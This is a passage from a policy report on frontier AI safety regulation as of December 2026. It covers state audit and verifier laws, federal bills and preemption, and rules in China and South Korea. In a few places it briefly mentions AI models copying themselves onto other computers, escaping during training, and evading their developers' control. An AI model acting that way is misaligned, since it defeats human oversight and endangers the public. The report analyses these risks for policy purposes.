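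The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It then writes and signs a report on whether the developer "substantially complied", where the developer departed from the requirements and why, and how well the developer's internal controls work, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power to do their jobs.

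Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The officials who enforce the law have no stated right to the full version. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these precautions are sensible, because a stolen description of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work.

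The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to go easy on a client whose business it wants next year. Illinois prohibits the most blatant conflicts of interest but allows this one. Auditors of company accounts are chosen and paid the same way and have the same incentive.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement and the duty to have a framework start in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions only the audit as starting later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower obligations as the duties that begin in 2027. The release report seems to begin then too, because the statute gives it no later date. MultiState points out that delaying the audit leaves about a year and a half after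 the signing to build the auditing expertise the law needs.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate the same models everywhere. If a company uses one framework for all three states, an auditor's published finding under the Illinois law that the company had broken its framework could also be useful evidence for California's attorney general, who has no auditor to rely on under SB 53.

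### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

California returned to auditing two months later, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would designate to assess developers' safety measures. The office of the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a landmark in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is more modest. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an organization can apply for designation, what expertise and independence it must show, and how it can lose its designation. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety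 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The law does not require any developer to hire such an organization, and failing to meet one of the resulting standards does not in itself make anyone liable. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system passed an audit under these standards, but the audit does not settle the case. The signed law does not create a new standards commission. Some descriptions of the bill still mention one because an earlier draft, covered in a California State Assembly committee analysis, included it.

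AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Under the final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. A covered audit assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not audit their own work, must keep their evidence for ten years, and must tell the client what they could not examine. If they break the rules, the agency can remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

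An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply to the client immediately after finishing a favourable report. It still bars a person who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit from helping to audit it for 12 months after leaving the client.

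These laws are preparation for a duty that California has not yet imposed. In the meantime, they may have little effect on Illinois's audits, because the first audits come a year before registration becomes compulsory and "state law" in a California statute probably means California law.

### What binds in December 2026

The table lists the start dates of the main duties separately. The date for SB 813 is an assumption based on California's usual rule that a bill takes effect on the January 1 after the governor signs it.

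| Law | In force | Threshold | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish and follow a framework; report at release; summarise internal risks; protect whistleblowers | The developer itself; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Framework "in detail"; report at release; summarise internal risks; file a disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
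| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Similar to California, plus an annual independent audit | An auditor whom the developer hires; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 | 1 January 2027; agency deadline 1 January 2028 | None for developers | State sets criteria for verifiers; developers owe nothing | Government Operations Agency | No fine; a verifier can lose its designation |
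| California AB 1405 | Registration duty from 1 January 2029 | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit | Auditors register and meet standards of independence | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

In December 2026, a frontier developer therefore has enforceable duties in one American state. Within weeks it will have them in three, though Illinois will require little at first. An enacted law with a future start date deserves some credit because companies prepare for it, but less than a law in force, because legislatures can still delay or weaken it. Colorado postponed its discrimination law, and New York's act lost its strongest duties after it was signed but before its start date.

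### Can a developer comply with a weak framework?

Suppose a large developer has a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. Its framework allows release if the model has a filter against such requests, but does not specify how good the filter must be. Outside testers get past the filter in an afternoon. The company summarises their results honestly in its release report and puts the model on sale.

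That company has very probably complied with SB 53, because it wrote a framework on the required subjects, followed it, and told the truth. The attorney general could sue if the framework had left out a required subject or if the company had called the filter effective, but the statute does not make the release itself a violation. A more careful rival is in greater legal danger if its framework promises two rounds of outside testing and it completes only one, because it has broken its own framework and can owe up to $1 million.

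The company could also lower its standards before releasing the model. If its framework had required a filter that resists expert testers, it could rewrite that requirement, release the model, and publish the change with a justification up to 30 days later. The change would be awkward to hide because the release report must summarise the steps taken under the framework. Embarrassment, though not a legal deterrent, may still deter a company with cautious corporate customers.

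Under New York's law, a vague framework might fail, because the developer must describe its practice "in detail", and the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to demand more. But a framework that describes poor precautions in full detail would pass. Under the original RAISE Act, the state could have argued that selling a model with such a flimsy filter created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

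In Illinois, an auditor examining the same company in 2028 would, on these facts, report that it had substantially complied. The audit would catch a developer that ignored its framework, which is a serious improvement on taking the company's word. The auditor can recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

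SB 813 comes closest to providing that verdict. The organizations it describes must have expertise in assessing model risks, so one of them could conclude that the filter was inadequate even if the company had fully followed its framework. The assessment would happen only if the developer requested it, and the developer could still release the model after reading it.

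## The United States federal government: bills, orders and voluntary agreements

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to control the catastrophic risks of their models. A company could sell a model with a weak filter against requests about biological weapons without breaking any federal AI safety rule. Congress had not passed such a statute by the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In early December, states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

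The federal government can still stop a model through export controls. Anthropic says these controls forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Export controls are binding, but they govern who may receive a technology, not which tests a developer must run or how much risk is acceptable.

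### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order binds the agencies, not the developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

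The framework was not public at first. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the president to publish it. It makes sense to keep test questions about weapons secret, but outsiders need to see the rules of the review to tell whether a participating company did anything demanding.

The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories but no more legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, who called it "morally binding". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

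The six questions give a quick verdict on the accord:

1. Is it law? No. Neither Congress nor an agency acting under a statute adopted it.
2. Is it in force? The companies have signed it, but no legal duty began that day.
3. Whom does it cover? The six signatories. A rival that stayed away owes nothing.
4. What must they do? The reported steps are process promises, which a company could keep while releasing a dangerous model.
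5. Who checks? An outside auditor, and an overseer whom Trump said he would name. Without a statute, the overseer can't demand documents or test a model against a company's will.
6. What happens on breach? Nothing under the accord itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might pursue a company that falsely told customers it was complying, but the offence would be the false claim.

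The accord may still do some good, because an outside auditor could find a problem the company had missed. But it does not create the missing federal rule.

### Attempts to displace state law

A valid federal statute can override, or preempt, state law. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have put more effort into preempting state AI laws than into passing a federal one.

The most direct attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that supporters put into a budget bill. Congress can override state laws by statute, so the moratorium would have been legally binding, but it would not have replaced those laws with any federal safety duty. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California passed SB 53 that autumn.

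Then, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge states' AI laws. The order also withholds some of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme, from any state whose AI rules count as "onerous", Broadband Breakfast reports.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. There is no federal law on frontier safety, so a state law on the subject has little to conflict with, and government lawyers would need other arguments, such as that the law burdens trade between states. The threat to withhold funding doesn't depend on winning in court, but a state can keep its law and go without the money.

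The White House (2026) followed on 20 March with a legislative framework, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". This proposal changes nobody's duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC voted on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's reading of the law, which judges don't have to follow.

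Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's discrimination law, but the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The suits may have contributed to the change, though Colorado had been postponing the law anyway. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado's law does not cover catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast mentions no suit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, though there may be one. At the end of November, the outlet was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

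The White House has had more success opposing a state bill by letter. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

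### The Great American AI Act

The bills now before Congress would take some power over frontier developers away from the states and, in exchange, give the federal government duties of its own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first proposal on 4 June 2026, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

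The draft covered companies with revenue above $500 million that had trained a frontier model. It would have made them publish a safety framework, report accidents, and undergo audits by licensed independent verification organizations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three state frontier laws. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, for example in hiring or lending.

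Trahan defended the trade in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she would accept preemption only alongside the strongest possible federal standard, because preemption without one amounts to a moratorium. The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to come back and check whether the law worked.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter predicting that technology companies would use the clause in court against state laws in general. Fiefia, who signed it, was still objecting in December,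 saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. It focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines much as California does. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees.

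The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Report at each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; annual audit; register; summarise risks from internal use |
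| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

This design closes a gap in California's law. A well-funded laboratory with almost no sales owes no fine under SB 53 but could owe one under the FRONTIER Act for a missing release report or an unreported incident. It would still be exempt from the framework and audit duties if its revenue stayed at or below $50 million over three years.

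The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The main difference from the state laws is that a new under secretary for AI security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the framework, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with whatever standards it chose to write down. How effective this is depends on the regulations, which the bill leaves to an official appointed by the commerce secretary.

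Fines would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that ignored its framework for thirty days could therefore owe $30 million. California's statute leaves open whether each day counts separately. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue under the federal law, but their cases would pause if the federal government brought its own.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 in one respect. It penalizes developers for false statements only in the release report, the registration statement, and the report that a very large developer sends the government after each assessment. SB 53 bans false statements by a frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models, wherever the developer makes them.

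### Licensed verifiers

An auditor under the FRONTIER Act checks whether a developer followed its plan, while a licensed verification organization would judge whether the plan is good enough. The bill's test is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

That test would be hard to apply because a verifier would have to measure the chance of a cure for a disease and the chance of an engineered epidemic on the same scale, and developers would have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the cure. The bill sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with large enough expected benefits could pass even if most people would find its risk intolerable.

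Each verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the developer would have fourteen days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. A developer that failed to respond or denied the verifier access would break the law, but the bill does not explicitly require developers to carry out the recommendations.

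Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill so far. He likes it because licensed verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes, whereas technical standards in a statute would soon go out of date. This is a good argument for keeping test procedures out of the statute, but not against Congress specifying how much risk is too much.

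Developers would choose their verifiers, as companies in Illinois will choose their auditors. The licence conditions reduce the resulting conflict of interest. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. That protection may attract firms to a new and risky line of work, but it also removes one reason to be careful.

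The assessments would also start late. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the department first licenses one with the capacity to take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If the department took its full 180 days on the regulations and then licensed a verifier immediately, about eighteen months would pass before developers had to hire one.

### Would the emergency power be an outcome duty?

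Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the secretary could issue the order without warning. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days, and be renewable only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

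Section 8 states a safety standard, as an outcome duty must, but a developer may lawfully train and sell a model that fails it until the secretary issues an order. The secretary could therefore create an outcome duty for one model at a time, as the European Commission can with a withdrawal order. The secretary's power would reach further than the EU's in one way, because it explicitly covers training and internal use.

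How often the secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Under a literal reading, a model with a useless filter against weapons requests presents such a risk from its first day on sale, even if no attacker is at work. A judge might instead apply the everyday meaning and require signs of an actual attack, in which case the power would often become available too late.

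Companies also have reason to worry, because a political appointee could halt a developer's main product for up to 45 days, and no court could review the order unless the company raised a constitutional claim. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, so developers can easily imagine a secretary acting for bad reasons.

In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers a different draft bill. As CNA describes it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Going to court protects the company from abuse but takes time, which matters if a model is copying itself onto other computers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

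Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill might not stop officials from repeating June's export controls if they gave a different reason.

### What section 9(b) would do to the states

Section 9(b), as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people who use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases.

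The meaning of "new" is likely to be disputed in court. It could mean obligations that states add after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests otherwise, because it lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

On that reading, the bill would leave a year in which neither California's framework duty nor a federal one could be enforced. Section 9 has no delayed start, so preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. The clause also has no expiry date, so it would displace state law permanently. The three-year limit that Fiefia criticised was in the June draft, not in this narrower bill.

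Some state rules would probably survive. The three areas include neither whistleblower protection, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, nor a ban on releasing dangerous models. A state could argue that it is still free to pass the ban that New York dropped, although developers would answer that such a ban obstructs the federal scheme.

### The November rewrite and the rival bills

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.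 She had not published the full text by the end of November.

A floor is hard to apply when a state law is stronger than the federal one on some points and weaker on others. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while the July bill gives them 72 hours, so California's rule is weaker on that point. California's ban on false statements is stronger, but its fines are probably lower. If courts compare whole statutes, one weak clause could endanger a state law that is better overall. If they compare clause by clause, companies must follow a mixture of federal and state rules, which they hoped preemption would prevent.

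The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

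This comes closer to an outcome duty than anything in the FRONTIER Act, because the developer must satisfy the government before releasing the model. The bill, as MeriTalk describes it, sets no safety threshold, so the NSA would in effect set one through its recommendations. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. That keeps a slow bureaucracy from blocking products indefinitely, but an understaffed review could approve dangerous models by default. A review before release would also come too late for a model that escapes during training.

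Senate negotiators, including Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, have also drafted a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It could serve some of the same purpose as New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk, depending on who can sue and what counts as reasonable.

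### One national standard or many state laws

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that one set of national rules would spare developers from having to follow differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The technology industry makes the same argument about AI law as a whole. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says states may define AI products differently and already impose conflicting duties. In his example, one law requires a company to verify a user's age while another restricts the personal data it would need to do so. He argues that such conflicts hurt small companies most and may drive some services out of a state.

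CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three laws that cover a handful of very rich companies.

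The patchwork argument is weakest for frontier safety, because the three state laws are so alike that a developer can meet most of their duties with one framework. Companies can comply with all three more easily than with the age-verification rules in Schruers's example. The argument would be stronger if ten more states passed frontier laws with different definitions.

Fiefia answers that states are "laboratories of democracy", where lawmakers can try out rules that Congress may later copy. The federal bills support him, since both of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals borrow heavily from state laws. But Fiefia also accepts that catastrophic risks cross state lines and that the federal government should deal with them. He therefore disagrees with industry less than it first appears. He objects to the federal government removing state rules before it has working ones of its own, and to its removing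 rules on subjects such as children's safety and fraud.

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Without a special preemption clause, courts could then strike down only the state rules that truly conflict with federal law. If Congress did match the strongest state, companies would get most of the uniformity they want, but they would give up the chance of a national standard weaker than California's.

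### What the November elections change

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. H.R. 9925 will expire with the old Congress, so Trahan will have to introduce her rewrite as a new bill. Her party will no longer need Obernolte's vote in the House.

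Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, including at least four from Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", and his administration opposed even Utah's modest bill. But Republicans are divided. Lawler supports mandatory reviews, and Thune and Cruz are negotiating over a power to block models, so a bill with some Republican votes is possible. Winning those votes may require accepting the preemption clause.

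Democrats can use other powers without the president. Committee chairs can subpoena companies about safety incidents and make executives testify under oath, and they have promised to investigate AI companies. Hearings would not impose a lasting safety duty, but they could reveal facts that the White House accord relies on companies to disclose.

The election may change state law sooner than federal law. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of these states can be very confident that Congress will act. Until a federal preemption statute passes, the Justice Department can stop a new state law only by winning in court.

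## China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and international agreements

Outside the EU and the United States, South Korea appears to be the only country whose national law imposes safety duties on developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. Its government has promised not to enforce those duties before late January 2027. China enforces its AI rules and requires companies to get state approval before offering a chatbot to the public, but most of the rules concern the content chatbots produce. The table applies the six questions to each country and to the two international arrangements.

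| | Is it law, and in force? | Whom does it cover? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public AI services | Yes, since 2023, with additions in 2025 and 2026 | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Pass a security assessment, register, control and label content | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Warnings, fines, suspension of the service |
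| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, since 22 January 2026 | For safety duties, models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Manage risks, protect users, report to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT | An order, then a fine of up to KRW 30 million; neither before late January 2027 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes, since 2025 | Mainly the government | Companies must cooperate with government policy | The government can investigate and advise | Nothing |
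| UK AI Security Institute | No | Developers that choose to cooperate | Give the institute access to models | The institute | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | A treaty, not in force | Countries that ratify it, and the EU | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI | A conference of the parties | No fine or order |
| US–China dialogue | No | The two governments | Exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | Nobody | Nothing |

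### China: permission to talk to the public

China's main rule on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without coming under these measures.

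Article 17 requires a provider to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise society. Regulators treat almost every public chatbot as such a service. The provider tests its own model, samples its training data and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, where officials put their own questions to the model. The procedure is formally a filing but works like a licence, because a provider that fails cannot launch.

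A technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial misconduct, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it.

China's content rule is an outcome duty, or very close to one, because the state sets a score and keeps a model off the market until it reaches that score. Neither the EU nor any American state does this for catastrophic risk. China's experience weakens the claim that outcome duties are too hard to write, but they are much easier to write for content, because an official can read an answer and judge it on the spot. Nobody has an equally simple test of whether a model would evade its developer's control.

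Article 4 of the measures prohibits output that incites people to overthrow the state, damages national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property and privacy. Some of these duties protect users, and others protect the Communist Party's hold on power.

Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video when it could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that seems to come from AI. The rules help against fraud and deepfakes but do not address models that can plan cyberattacks.

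### Companions, ethics committees and loss of control

China's newest rules deal with emotional harm. The CAC and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). They cover AI that imitates human personality, thinking and ways of speaking in continuous emotional interaction with users (Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). The typical product is a virtual friend or partner.

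China's rules forbid humanized interactive services from giving minors content that encourages unsafe behaviour, provokes extreme emotions or promotes harmful habits. Article 14 also bans some services outright, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services*. These duties overlap with the EU's Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must always assess. But the Chinese rules depend on the type of product, regardless of the model's size. A computation threshold would make no sense here, because a chatbot running on a small model can still harm a lonely teenager.

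*China's new AI rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the country's earlier measures as focused on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection, with little guidance on ethics or AI agents. Regulators have started to address ethics. Latham & Watkins report that measures issued on 20 March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Certain high-risk work that affects human behaviour, emotions or health also needs a review by outside experts.

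An ethics committee could object to a model before anyone outside the company has used it, something the chatbot measures do not provide for. It might well object to training a model that could escape, but these measures, as the law firm describes them, do not require anyone to test for that danger.

No binding Chinese rule seems to give developers a specific duty to prevent loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state, not developers, to improving risk monitoring and safety supervision. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it is guidance, so companies may ignore it.

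The content rules happen to cover part of the misuse problem. A public chatbot that gave instructions for making a bomb would almost certainly break the ban on promoting terrorism, and the CAC could suspend it. The rules are less useful against someone who downloads a model's weights and removes its safeguards, since no registered service is involved. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, and its models are easily hijacked, which suggests that passing the assessment doesn't guarantee security.

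China could add frontier safety duties faster than most countries. It already has a registry, a test before launch and officials who are used to refusing permission, so the Cyberspace Administration of China could add questions about weapons to the test without a new statute. The test would not cover models that companies use only internally.

### South Korea: a frontier law with its sanctions on hold

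South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Asia News Network headline *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* overstates the case, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models had already applied for more than five months.

The act sets transparency duties for generative AI, requires human oversight and documentation for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, and sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case its operator must follow both sets of rules.

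South Korea's law classes frontier models as "high-performance AI". Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as a cumulative 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Unlike California, South Korea does not exempt developers with low revenue from the sanctions, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could be covered.

Article 32 contains the safety duties. An operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and must have a risk management system that can detect safety incidents and respond to them. It must also report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has done this. Article 32 does not require the operator to publish a safety framework, so outsiders will find it harder to compare a Korean developer's promises with its conduct than they would in California.

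The act also sets no level of risk at which a model must stay off the market. A developer that assessed a serious danger, reduced it slightly and reported this to the ministry could argue that it had complied. The ministry could reply that the reduction was inadequate, and the result would depend on guidelines that the ministry can rewrite.

South Korea's fines are very small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* gives a maximum of KRW 30 million, about $20,000. California's maximum is roughly fifty times as large and is not generally considered severe. Only three breaches can lead to a fine in South Korea: not telling users that a service runs on AI, not appointing a domestic representative where the law requires one, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct a violation.

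A company that ignores Article 32 is therefore fined only if the ministry discovers the violation and issues an order, and the company then defies it. The order matters much more than the fine, because a company with a Korean business to protect would be foolish to fight its regulator over $20,000. But a developer that expected a suspension to cost far more than the fine could pay it and carry on, unless the government found another law to use against it.

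For now, the ministry isn't issuing orders either. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes a wider grace period that also covers investigations and corrective orders. If only fines were suspended, the ministry could still investigate a dangerous model and order its developer to fix it.

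South Korea's government wants to reduce the initial burden on businesses, and it offers them a help desk during the period without enforcement. Asia News Network reports that the government may extend this period, depending on international standards and market conditions. The EU also gave developers a year without enforcement, but its AI Act fixed the end date. In South Korea the ministry chooses the date, and companies have good reason to ask for more time.

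As of December 2026, South Korea's AI duties apply but nobody can yet enforce them. The EU was in the same position in the spring. Enforcement in South Korea could begin from 22 January 2027 if the ministry does not extend the grace period.

### Japan: a statute without penalties

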